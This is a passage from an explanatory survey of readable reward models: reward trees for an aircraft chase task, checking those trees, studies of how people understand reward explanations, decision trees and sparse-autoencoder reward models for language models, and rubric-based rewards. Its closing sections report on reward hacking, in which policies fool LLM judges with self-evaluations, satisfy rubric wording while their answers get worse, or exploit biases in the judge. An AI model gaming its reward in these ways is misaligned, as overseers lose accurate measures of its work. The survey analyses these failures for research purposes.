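The tree captures the altitude rule, which matters most for safety, at the right threshold, but it captures the distance rule only partly. Because it has no distance split below 43.3, it gives the agent no distance-based reason to close the gap from 43 to the ideal 20, or to stop at 20 instead of flying into the other jet. Bewley and colleagues suggest that too few labels bore on this distinction, and that a better choice of pairs might have revealed it.

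They take the tree's use of features absent from the true reward as a sign of some causal confusion. The rule about a growing gap may still have helped, since the agent trained on this tree scored slightly better than one trained on the true reward.

But almost any rule looks sensible to someone searching for a reason for it, so it helps to write down the expected rules before looking at the tree. That is also the best way to notice a missing rule, such as the one about a distance of 20.

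A chart of two features shows a tree's reward exactly only if every split uses one of those two features. Otherwise the leaves' boxes overlap, and Bewley and Lecue coloured the overlaps with an average weighted by the number of recorded steps in each leaf. This average can hide a leaf that has few steps but an extreme reward. Bewley and colleagues avoided the problem for the Chase task by drawing only a part of the tree, starting at the root, that splits only on distance and altitude.

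### Explaining one flight

A tree also explains the score of a single run. Exactly one leaf applies at each step, and the tests on the path to that leaf are the reasons for the reward. Listing only the tests whose outcome changes keeps the explanation short. For drive A under the car's three-leaf tree, the list would be:

- Step 1: distance is 2 or more, and heading error is 45 or more. Reward 0.
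- Steps 2 and 3: heading error drops below 45. Reward 1.
- Step 4: distance drops below 2. Reward 3.

Bewley and colleagues produced a similar list for flight 191 of 200, one of the rare flights that broke the altitude limit. Its 20 steps passed through leaves 16, 15, 11 and 7. The reward rose over the first 16 steps as the distance shrank to between 43.3 and 73, then fell sharply when the jet dropped below an altitude of 50. The true rewards, once rescaled, rose and fell in much the same way. Bewley and colleagues know of no method that could extract such a compact account from a neural network.

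The list explains flight 191's score, but not why the agent still went below 50 so late in training. The agent may have mispredicted the jet's motion, or it may have followed a plan that accepted a few low rewards to get higher ones.

The same method works for a whole training history. Bewley and Lecue counted the steps each run spent in each leaf and multiplied the counts by the leaf rewards, which splits the usual learning curve into one curve per leaf. In a FoodLava run with oracle labels and a nine-leaf tree, the agent at first divided its time about equally between leaf 2 and leaf 9, which covered the food. Leaf 9 came to dominate around run 250, and in the remaining failures the agent got stuck in leaf 1. For RoboCar, such a record helped them work out how the reward for facing away from the goal had shaped the agent's training.

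### From a leaf back to its labels

If a leaf's reward looks odd, one can trace it back through the fitting stages, first to the flights whose steps the leaf averages and then to those flights' labels.

Bewley and colleagues traced a low-altitude leaf near the top of the Chase tree. It contains 30 steps from four flights. To see how such an average behaves, suppose that the four flights spent 12, 9, 6 and 3 steps there and had estimated returns per step of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. (These figures are invented.) The leaf's reward is then

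$$\frac{12(0.1) + 9(0.2) + 6(0.3) + 3(0.6)}{30} = 0.22$$

The reward would be 0.30 without the first flight and 0.18 without the last, so anyone who doubts the value should start with the labels on the first flight. Leaving out a flight only approximates the effect of removing a label, because changing the labels also shifts the estimated returns of other flights, and finding the exact effect requires a refit.

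This leaf has a much lower reward than its sibling, which shares all its conditions except the altitude test. To find out why, Bewley and colleagues searched the labels for comparisons between a flight that entered the low-altitude leaf and one that visited the sibling. They found 49, and in every one the oracle preferred the flight that had stayed out of the low-altitude leaf.

The 49-to-0 score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all 49 losses belong to the same four flights. Each label also applies to a whole flight, so a flight that dropped too low may have lost for some other reason. Bewley and colleagues identify a few labels as more informative. Flights 43 and 56 had low estimated returns, yet they beat flights 21 and 47, which had entered the low-altitude leaf. Because the winners had little else in their favour, altitude is a more likely explanation for these losses than for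 a loss to an excellent flight.

We know this explanation is right because the oracle's true reward is known. The four flights spent an average of 7.5 steps in the leaf, which lowered their true reward by about 750 points each. With a human evaluator, we could test the explanation by showing them new pairs of flights that differ mainly in altitude.

The trace also suggests that the tree tests altitude in at least two places, which a quick reading would miss. The losing flights that Bewley and colleagues mention are 18, 21, 47 and 48, which are all four flights in the leaf. Flight 191 was also penalised for low altitude, but it is not in that leaf. Someone who finds one altitude rule therefore cannot assume that it covers every case.

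### The leaf that rested on one step

Bewley and colleagues also plotted the tree's reward against the true reward for every step of the 200 flights they had used to fit the tree. The correlation was 0.903. Each leaf appears as a horizontal line of points, because the tree gives all its steps the same reward, and most of the lines were at the right height for the true rewards of those steps.

Leaf 13 contained a single step, from flight 77, and gave it a high reward although the other jet was more than 73 units away. Flight 77 was the eighth best of the 200 flights, and the procedure had assigned this step an equal share of the flight's return.

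The leaf probably survived pruning because it helped the tree predict some preference labels correctly. If the tree had underrated the flight, a high reward for one unusual step would raise that flight's predicted return and barely change the others. The danger is that an agent would earn the same high reward in any state that met the leaf's conditions, not just at the step that created it.

The plot requires the true reward, but printing the number of steps beside each leaf would have revealed the problem with leaf 13 without it or any extra data. The number of different flights is even more useful, because 20 steps from one flight all carry the same share of the same return and so amount to one piece of evidence. A minimum count per leaf would prevent such leaves altogether. Standard software for regression trees offers this setting, but the published procedure for reward trees doesn't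 include it.

### Checking every state at once

People can reliably read a tree with three leaves one leaf at a time, but this is error-prone with 17 leaves, especially if the same feature appears in several branches. A program can answer many questions about the tree exactly. A leaf's box, the region of feature space it covers, limits only the features tested on the path to that leaf.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether any state below an altitude of 50 has a reward above 0.5. The program checks every leaf and reports those whose altitude range includes values below 50 and whose reward exceeds 0.5. If it reports none, no such state exists. The result covers every possible combination of feature values, including those that no flight has reached.

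The car's tree shows how this reveals a missing test. We check three boxes to see whether the car can earn more than 2 while its heading error is above 90 degrees. It can, anywhere within 2 metres of the goal, because leaf 1 has a reward of 3 and no test on heading. That is a fault if the car is supposed to park facing a particular way.

Bewley and colleagues present verification as a benefit of reward trees, but they did not formally check the Chase tree. The tree might well have failed such a check. Leaf 16, where flight 191 began with a fairly good reward, contained several steps with very low true rewards. Bewley and colleagues suggest that this leaf needed another split, perhaps at an altitude of 50. If the leaf's box does extend below 50, the program would report leaf 16 whenever its reward exceeded the engineer's limit.

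A report of this kind can be a false alarm, because the boxes ignore the relationships between features. For example, a leaf's limits may allow horizontal distance to exceed total distance, which is impossible. Someone has to check whether a reported box contains any state that can occur. Ignoring these relationships cannot hide a forbidden state, because a box that contains no forbidden combination of values contains no forbidden state.

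For one condition on altitude, the program makes at most 17 altitude checks and 17 reward checks. More elaborate questions also take little computation. To test whether a larger angle to the other jet can ever raise the reward when all else stays equal, the program compares the leaves in pairs, and 17 leaves form only 136 pairs.

The same question is much harder for a neural network. The reward network in the aircraft experiments had 768 units, each of which multiplies its input by one of two slopes, depending on the input's sign. If we knew which slope applied at each unit, the network would be a linear function, and a standard algorithm could find its highest reward below an altitude of 50. But there are 2⁷⁶⁸ patterns of slopes, or about 10²³¹. Verification software avoids trying them all by ruling out large groups at once. However, Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem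 is NP-complete for networks of closely related units, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

Good software might answer this question quickly for a reward network with 30 inputs, which is small by current standards. But checking the tree is always fast, takes a few lines of code, and returns a readable rule when the check fails.

### A low reward forbids nothing

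A tree can pass such a check and still produce an agent that breaks the limit. Suppose the tree gives a reward of 0.1 per step in a forbidden region, 0.5 in the ordinary region and 1.0 in the best region. The tree passes any reasonable check on its rewards because forbidden states have the lowest reward. But a 20-step flight with one step in the forbidden region and 19 in the best has a return of 0.1 + 19 = 19.1, while one that stays in the ordinary region has a return of 20 × 0.5 = 10. An agent that maximises its return will therefore cut through the forbidden region to reach the best one.

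A safe route to the best region may not help. If it takes two ordinary steps, the flight earns 2 × 0.5 + 18 = 19.0, slightly less than the 19.1 it earns by crossing the forbidden region. The tree only lowers the reward for entering that region, and here the loss is smaller than the gain from arriving one step sooner.

The shortcut would be worse than 20 ordinary steps only if the forbidden region's reward were below −9. The fitting procedure could not produce such a reward for Chase, where it made all the rewards positive.

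An engineer can set the penalty by hand. If all other rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the forbidden region has a reward of −20, a 20-step flight that enters it totals at most −20 + 19 = −1, while a flight that stays out totals at least 0, so every safe flight ranks above every unsafe one. The reward is then no longer learned entirely from labels, but Bewley and colleagues expect real applications to benefit from some hand-coded expert knowledge.

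Even this guarantee applies only when outcomes are known. Suppose a plan reaches the best region one step sooner, for a gain of 0.5, but has a 2% chance of spending one of its steps in the forbidden region. That step would earn −20 instead of 1, so the risk lowers the expected reward by 0.02 × 21 = 0.42. This is less than the gain, so the agent should accept the risk. A larger penalty makes the agent more cautious, but it will still accept a small enough risk.

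The agent also has to judge these risks correctly, and in the aircraft experiments it relied on neural networks to predict the jet's motion. If the networks predict an altitude of 52 but the jet drops to 49, the jet breaks the limit even though the reward tree is correct. The planner also looks only ten steps ahead, so it may detect a dangerous descent too late.

The eight violations in 500 test flights could have occurred because a leaf had no altitude test, because reward elsewhere outweighed the violation, because the prediction was wrong, or because the search missed a better plan. Bewley and colleagues did not separate these causes. A first check would be to run the tree on the predicted and actual courses of those eight flights. If the predicted course earned a high reward and the actual one a low reward, the prediction was wrong. A more direct way to enforce a hard limit would be to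 reject any plan predicted to cross it, whatever its return, although this also depends on the predictions.

### Do people understand reward trees?

The people who designed the method did all these readings, and they knew the true reward functions. Nobody seems to have tested whether a pilot or a safety engineer could read the trees as well. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other ways to explain rewards.

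In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah compared many kinds of reward explanations. As the number of features in the reward grew, participants had a higher workload and understood the reward less well. Giving people the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity. This is encouraging for trees, because a printed tree shows the reward directly. But participants given full or nearly full information also had a higher workload. Summaries that grouped related features were the next best for understanding, and in the complex scenarios they were associated with a lower workload and better ratings. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) reports a similar trade-off from a series of experiments, some of which also varied how many tasks people had to do at once.

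A later experiment is closer to reward trees because it divided the possible states into regions. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, gave 51 people heat maps of the rewards on a five-by-five grid. Each map merged the squares into one to eight regions. Some maps grouped squares with similar rewards, while others used an irrelevant rule, such as vertical strips, and so described the rewards badly. The researchers could therefore vary a map's complexity separately from its distortion, which is the average squared error of someone who guesses the reward from the map.

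They measured understanding in two ways. For the ranking score, participants ordered features by importance. The score is the number of pairwise rankings shared with the true order, divided by the number of distinct pairwise rankings across both orders. If the true order is A, B, C and a participant answers A, C, B, the two orders share two of four rankings, for a score of 0.5. For the path score, participants drew the best route across the grid. The score is 1 minus the reward they lost as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst routes, much like an oracle regret ratio with the scale reversed. They measured workload with a standard questionnaire.

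The table gives the rank correlations for the 45 participants in the analysis, on one grid with random rewards and another where the reward fell steadily with distance from a single square.

| Relationship | Random rewards | Reward falling with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and ranking score | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| Distortion and path score | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) |

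People understood accurate maps much better than distorted ones, and more complex maps generally took more effort. In a second experiment, 47 people saw rewards that depended on colour. Distortion again lowered the ranking score but had no significant relationship with the path score. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that the harder visualisations may explain this, so how an explanation looks may matter as well as how much it contains.

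A reward tree is also a division into regions with one reward each. It describes the agent's objective with zero distortion, because the agent trains on those rewards. The drawback is complexity, since 17 leaves are about twice as many regions as anyone in the experiment had to read. If a designer merges leaves to make the tree easier to present, the merged tree is a simplified explanation of the real one, and its distortion is no longer zero.

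The complexity measure that Sanneman and colleagues used may also be poorly suited to trees. It measures how much information a region conveys about the state, which is 3 bits for eight equally common regions and about 4.1 bits for 17. A leaf that holds one step in 4,000 adds almost nothing to this number, but a reader has to study it as carefully as any other leaf, and in Chase such a leaf was the most misleading one in the tree.

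*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compared complete descriptions of an agent's policy with descriptions of how it differs from a familiar one. When the complete description was no longer than the contrastive one, people generally preferred the complete one on at least one measure. When the contrastive description was much shorter, there was no significant difference. This gives little support for hiding most of a 17-leaf tree to save space.

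*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested 124 people on a simple strategy game. Each person saw either saliency maps, bars showing the agent's predictions of different kinds of future reward, both, or neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. Reward information alone may therefore not be enough to make an agent understandable.

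*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) included decision trees among several kinds of explanation for people working with an agent, but it highlights the benefits only of counterfactual reasoning. A program can easily generate counterfactuals from a reward tree. To show what would have earned a step more reward, it finds the nearest box with a higher value and lists the features that would have to change. Readers might get more from a tool that answers such questions than from a printed diagram.

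Researchers could test reward trees directly by planting a fault, such as a missing altitude split, and measuring how often people find it in trees of 5, 10, 20 and 40 leaves. They should also check whether reading the tree works better than watching the agent. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has a suitable design, which uses a real robot arm and a reward that underspecifies one feature. Before giving corrective demonstrations, participants either get no guidance, watch the robot act on its current reward, or read a sentence that names the feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies a similar idea to preference labels, using explanations to guide people's answers to ten comparisons per task. Both studies judge an explanation partly by the reward the robot learns afterwards, which is a more demanding test than asking people whether the explanation was clear.

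## Decision trees in reward models for language models

Bewley and colleagues fitted reward trees whose rules all use features chosen by an engineer, such as altitude or roll. Developers also use preference labels to train chatbots, but in that case an evaluator compares two written responses to the same prompt, and neither comes with a list of measurements.

Text is easier in one respect, because a chatbot's reward model usually gives one number to a whole response. The response is then like a trajectory with a single step, so there is no need to divide a return among many steps. The reward model is normally a language model whose last layer turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into that number.

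Useful features for a tree to split on are hard to find. A program can count words or bullet points, but a tree limited to such counts cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one with the same counts. The soft trees of Kalra and Brown learned their own tests from pixels, but someone then had to interpret those tests. A test on correctness would be easy to understand, but someone would first have to read and rate each response.

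### Five ratings and a small tree

In January 2025, Min Li published a design that leaves the reading to a neural network and the final decision to a tree. It came out through RLHFlow, an open-source project on reward models. The training data are from HelpSteer2, a collection of responses that people rated from 0 to 4 on five qualities:

- Helpfulness: how helpful the response is overall.
- Correctness: whether it includes all the relevant facts without errors.
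- Coherence: how consistent and clear it is.
- Complexity: how much expertise someone would need to write it.
- Verbosity: how much detail it gives, relative to what the prompt asked for.

People also recorded which of two responses they preferred.

Li started from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a reward model with 27 billion parameters trained on preference labels in the usual way. Li retrained only its last layer, to predict the five ratings instead of a single score. This step comes from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced the reward model ArmoRM.

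The retrained network then rated both responses in each HelpSteer2 pair. Li subtracted the second response's ratings from the first's and fitted a decision tree that predicts the human preference from the five differences. Each leaf holds the proportion of its training pairs in which people preferred the first response.

The algorithm grows the tree greedily, choosing the split with the lowest negative log-likelihood. If people preferred the first response in half of 100 pairs, the loss before splitting is 69.3. Splitting the pairs into two groups of 50, where people preferred the first response in 80% of one group and 20% of the other, lowers the loss to 50.0. Bewley and colleagues found this criterion too slow for their trees, where one flight passes through many leaves. In the language model trees, every pair lands in exactly one leaf, so standard software can fit the tree quickly.

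Li limited the tree to a depth of 3, which allows at most seven tests and eight leaves. The tree for the aircraft chase has 17 leaves, more than twice as many.

### One comparison

The model's documentation, RLHFlow's *Interpreting Language Model Preferences Through the Lens of Decision Trees*, includes a worked example with two responses to a math problem. Jane has 12 apples, gives away 4, buys 1 more, and splits the rest equally among herself and her two siblings. The first response divides 9 apples by three people and gets 3 each. The second leaves out Jane, divides by two to get 4.5, and then gives 4 as the answer.

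| Quality | First response | Second response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.72 | −0.26 | 3.98 |
| Correctness | 3.79 | −0.24 | 4.03 |
| Coherence | 3.66 | 2.44 | 1.22 |
| Complexity | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Verbosity | 1.81 | 1.72 | 0.09 |

The tree begins with helpfulness. According to Li, it draws its first distinctions at differences of about 0.03 in either direction, and its predictions are more than 85% confident once the difference is substantial. A lead of 3.98 is about as large as the scale allows, so the first response wins easily. (The program prints 0 as its answer. This must be a position counted from zero, because in the notation of Li's post a 0 would mean that the second response is better.)

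The lower tests in a tree matter more when two responses have similar ratings. For example, a tree with only three tests could pick the more helpful response if the helpfulness ratings differ by more than 0.5, and otherwise pick the more correct one (the thresholds are invented). If response X is rated 3.0 for helpfulness and 2.0 for correctness, and response Y is rated 2.6 and 2.5, their helpfulness ratings differ by only 0.4, so the tree compares correctness and picks Y.

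### A judge of pairs, not a scorer

Li's tree takes the differences between two responses' ratings as input, so it has no output for a single response. The comparison function in RLHFlow's code therefore requires a prompt and two responses. The network gives each response its own five ratings, but the tree cannot combine them into one score.

The reward trees in the aircraft experiments assign numbers first and derive preferences from them, so their preferences always form a consistent ranking. A tree on differences can instead produce circular preferences. If the invented example also had a response Z, with 2.2 for helpfulness and 3.0 for correctness, Y would beat X and Z would beat Y, both on correctness, but X would beat Z because it leads by 0.8 in helpfulness. No reward function can reproduce these three results, because it would have to give each response a higher number than the one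 it beat. Li does not say whether the published trees ever produce such cycles.

The order of the responses can also affect which one is preferred. If the tree's top test is whether the first response is rated more than 0.03 higher than the second, a pair rated 3.00 and 3.01 goes down the same branch in either order. Unless a lower test separates the two orders, the tree then prefers whichever response is in a particular position. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results would fix this.

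Common training algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), need a score for every response. There are a few ways to get one from Li's tree, though Li reports no policy trained with any of them:

- Compare each new response with a fixed reference response and use the tree's probability as the reward. The reward then has at most eight different values, and a policy whose responses already reach the best leaf has nothing more to gain.
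- Generate several responses to the same prompt, compare them all, and reward each by its average probability of winning. Eight responses make 28 pairs, but the large network only has to rate eight texts, and the tree's share of the work is negligible.
- Use the tree to label pairs, and train the policy with an algorithm that learns from preferences directly.

The tree is best suited to labelling pairs, since Li fitted it to that task. However, a policy that learns from labels does not maximise a reward that people can read, which removes part of the original reason for using a reward tree.

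ArmoRM avoids the problem by scoring each response with a weighted sum of its ratings. A second network, the gating network, chooses the weights to suit the prompt, so honesty can count for more in one conversation than in another. Li's tree applies the same tests to a poem and a medical question. But a reader of ArmoRM has to trust a network for the weights as well as for the ratings. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which a function combines several ratings into one number. The function can be a weighted sum or another learned model. It could also be a tree fitted to the ratings of single responses, which would give PPO the score it needs.

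### How it did on benchmarks

RewardBench tests reward models on pairs of responses with a known better answer. In January 2025, Li's model led the leaderboard with 95.4%, compared with 94.3% for the network it was built on. A smaller version with about 8 billion parameters scored 94.5%, compared with 93.1% for the network it was built on. Both models made about a fifth fewer errors than their original networks.

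Li's results don't establish that the tree made the model more accurate, because Li also retrained the last layer on new ratings and fitted the tree to new preference labels, and reports no version that combines the same ratings with a weighted sum instead of a tree. The closest comparison is Dorka's model in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, which starts from the same 27-billion-parameter network, predicts a distribution for each of the same five qualities, and combines the distributions with a gating network. Its score of 94.4% is weak evidence in favour of the tree, because the gating network learned from different preference labels.

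The leaderboard is now out of date, because *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the test with a harder one that uses mostly new prompts written by people. For most questions, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

| Reward model | RewardBench, January 2025 | RewardBench 2, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Li's tree, 27 billion parameters | 95.4 | No published score found |
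| Dorka's model | 94.4 | 76.7 |
| Network that both started from | 94.3 | 75.3 |
| Highest score in the newer table | – | 84.1 |

Li's model would probably score close to its two relatives, but this is a guess. The newer format also suits it badly, because the model compares pairs of responses instead of scoring each one. It could choose among four responses by comparing them in pairs, but its preferences might be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. It also lacks the scores needed for one category, which uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and checks whether the correct answers' scores are closer together than the gap between correct and incorrect ones.

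Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for existing models than for models they had trained themselves, and suggest that developers may have ended up optimising for the first benchmark. A one-point lead on that benchmark in early 2025 is therefore weak evidence of a better model.

A good score on the new benchmark would not be enough to show how well a policy trained on the reward model would perform. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses, benchmark scores correlated strongly with the results (0.87). They then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, but some of the highest scorers produced poor ones, mainly when the reward model and the policy started from different language models. Someone who wants to use a readable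 reward model should therefore rebuild it on the policy's starting model rather than download the version with the best score.

### Do language models favour detail more than people do?

Li also used trees to study how language models judge text. The question was whether their choices follow the same qualities as people's choices.

Li showed 34 language models 2,448 pairs of responses from HelpSteer2 and asked which response was better. Each pair appeared twice, the second time with the responses in reverse order, and Li kept a choice only if it stayed the same. Every model was consistent on fewer than 80% of the pairs, 13 on fewer than half, and five on fewer than 10%. Li dropped the models below 20%. For each remaining model, Li fitted a tree of depth 3 to its choices, using differences between the human ratings as inputs, and fitted another tree to the human preferences.

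The trees for people and for GPT-4o were very similar, with helpfulness at the root, then correctness, then coherence. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, had verbosity at the root. Li then refitted each tree 100 times on resampled data and averaged how much each quality contributed. The models that agreed most with people relied mainly on helpfulness and correctness. Small Llama models relied heavily on verbosity, although people's choices hardly depended on it.

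The contrast with people may partly reflect who rated helpfulness. Helpfulness is an overall judgement, and people supplied both that judgement and the preferences. If people find detailed responses more helpful, their helpfulness ratings already reflect verbosity, so a tree that splits on helpfulness gains little from also splitting on verbosity. The trees for language models use people's ratings rather than the models' own, so splitting on helpfulness doesn't account for a model's preference for verbosity in the same way. A fairer test would have each language model rate helpfulness itself, or leave helpfulness out of all the trees.

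Verbosity also differs from length. A two-sentence reply to a yes-or-no question can be rated more verbose than a long answer to a question that needs one. Li describes the result as a bias towards longer responses, but testing that directly would require counting words.

Discarding inconsistent choices may also have affected the weaker models' trees. If a model was consistent on 30% of the pairs, about 730 would remain, presumably those where the responses differed most obviously. Its tree would then describe how it chose in those cases, but would not show that it usually chose by position.

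Comparisons among language models avoid the problem with helpfulness because all the models worked with the same human ratings. The difference between GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B is therefore more convincing than the difference between language models and people. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the finding may not apply to current ones. These trees are only post hoc explanations, unlike the tree in Li's reward model.

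### What the tests leave hidden

The tree in Li's reward model has at most seven tests, so anyone can see how it combines the ratings. If the tree tested verbosity at the root, an engineer would notice immediately and could remove the test.

Nobody can see how the network arrives at the ratings. A tree with no split on verbosity could still favour padded answers if the network rates them as more helpful. Researchers can test for this with the counterfactual inputs that Michaud and colleagues used on reward networks, by adding uninformative sentences to a response and checking whether its helpfulness rating rises.

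The benchmark results suggest that the ratings cover more than their names indicate. Li's model got 93.9% right in RewardBench's safety category, although none of the five qualities is safety. The tree's only inputs are the ratings, so one of them must reflect something about harm. For example, the network might give a low helpfulness rating to a thorough answer to a dangerous question. This helps the benchmark score, but a reader who takes "helpfulness" literally will misunderstand what the tree rewards.

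The two versions of the model also score the apple problem differently. The larger one rates the wrong answer −0.26 for helpfulness, which is below the bottom of the human scale, while the smaller one rates it 2.17 in RLHFlow's documentation. Both select the right answer, so the difference doesn't change the result here, but it is far more than the 0.03 at which the larger model's tree starts to distinguish responses.

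Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested whether reward models encode these qualities. They froze each reward model and trained a simple classifier on its internal representation, much as Li did with the last layer. In the easier version of the test, the classifier only has to tell high ratings from low ones. For an 8-billion-parameter model by Dorka, it was right 69.8% of the time on helpfulness, 70.3% on correctness and 91.1% on complexity.

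The 91.1% is probably less impressive than it seems. Five other models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and three scored exactly 82.2% on verbosity. These identical scores would arise if the classifiers always gave the most common label, which applied to about nine in ten responses in the complexity test and eight in ten in the verbosity test. Dorka's model scored 79.9% on verbosity, below the 82.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences but struggle to capture several qualities at once. Some of the errors may also come from noise in the human ratings.

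Separate ratings can still have benefits other than readability. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2026) reports that adding scores for several attributes makes reward models harder to exploit on prompts unlike those in their training data, where other defences struggled.

### Thousands of features instead of five ratings

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* takes its features from a network's internal activity rather than from people's ratings. A smaller network, the autoencoder, learns to rebuild that activity from a few features at a time, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable idea.

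The method trains the autoencoder on the activity halfway through a Llama 3 model, at the last token of each sentence, so that the features describe the meaning of whole passages and not single words. It then removes the upper half of the model. The reward is a weighted sum of the active features,

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where *zᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight. The weights come from ordinary preference labels. In the version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the dictionary has 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active for any one response. Unlike Li's tree, this model scores single responses, so PPO can use it directly.

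It scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2. Replacing the autoencoder with an untrained layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4%, so the dictionary helps. The paper presents 73.6% as the best result among the models it compares, but it leaves out the strongest ones. Malik and colleagues' table gives the model 73.8% and lists 17 models with higher scores. Still, a weighted sum of features scored slightly higher than a conventional Skywork reward model with nearly twice as many parameters (71.8%).

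To test whether they could adjust the reward by hand, the researchers picked a feature that tended to be active in safe responses and multiplied its weight. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety-related prompts and hardly changed for anything else. Li's tree doesn't allow such a precise intervention because it has no safety rating to adjust.

The feature names are less reliable. GPT-4o wrote them from passages that activated each feature. The examples for one rewarded feature, which it named "ethical considerations", include advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A policy trained on this reward might increase its reward by adding polite closings. Another feature, named "derogatory and offensive", lowers the reward and was active in a mild joke about a bartender and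 in advice to live frugally and use aliases.

These scores are also harder to interpret than a path of three tests in a tree, since up to 192 features can contribute to each one. Like any linear reward, the sum cannot represent interactions between features.

The Structural Reward Model (2025) uses side models for separate dimensions of quality, instead of one network with five outputs. Calderon and colleagues (2025) explain existing preferences post hoc in terms of concepts. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a tree to organise the criteria that a reward model applies when it writes out its reasoning before judging. The tree is meant to help find errors in that reasoning.

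### Written rubrics

By 2026, much of the work on readable rewards for language models used rubrics. A rubric is a checklist for a particular task, and a language model acting as judge decides whether a response meets each item. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for turning the verdicts into a reward:

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

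Here *sᵢ* is 1 if the response meets item *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *wᵢ* is the item's weight, which is negative if the item describes something to avoid. Clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1.

This is a linear reward over yes-or-no features, and like other linear rewards, it lets a response make up for missing a critical item by satisfying easier ones. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 4 points for the correct dose, and 2 points each for mentioning side effects, advising a visit to the doctor and using plain language. A response with the wrong dose that meets the three easy items earns 6 of the 10 points, while one with the right dose and nothing else earns 4. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes policies that learn to make up for missed critical items in this way.

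A tree could prevent it by testing the dose first and giving a reward of 0 to every response that gets it wrong. Unlike a flight, a chatbot's response has only one score, so no later step can make up for the failed test. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* considers a related remedy that groups items so that a response earns credit only if it meets all of them. However, a policy that never gets the dose right receives no reward for improving anything else, so it may learn slowly.

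Neither a tree nor better grouping helps if the judge's verdicts are wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models fooled the judge by adding long evaluations of their own answers, and other work suggesting that gains on self-graded rubrics may not persist under a stronger judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists further findings from the same year, including that some policies met the literal wording of a rubric while their answers got worse overall, and that some exploited hidden biases of the judge.

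*Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds that on tasks unlike those in training, true quality rises and then declines as the policy continues to optimise the rubric. The same pattern had been seen with opaque reward models, and being able to read every rubric item does not prevent it. The paper proposes randomly leaving out some items at each training step so that the policy does not keep optimising the same checklist. *RubricArmor* instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

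*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the policy fewer ways to mislead the judge. It uses ordinary programs to check items wherever possible, and shows the judge only the evidence it needs for each remaining item. A program can confirm that a response is in the right language or doesn't repeat itself, but the judge still has to decide whether medical advice is sound.
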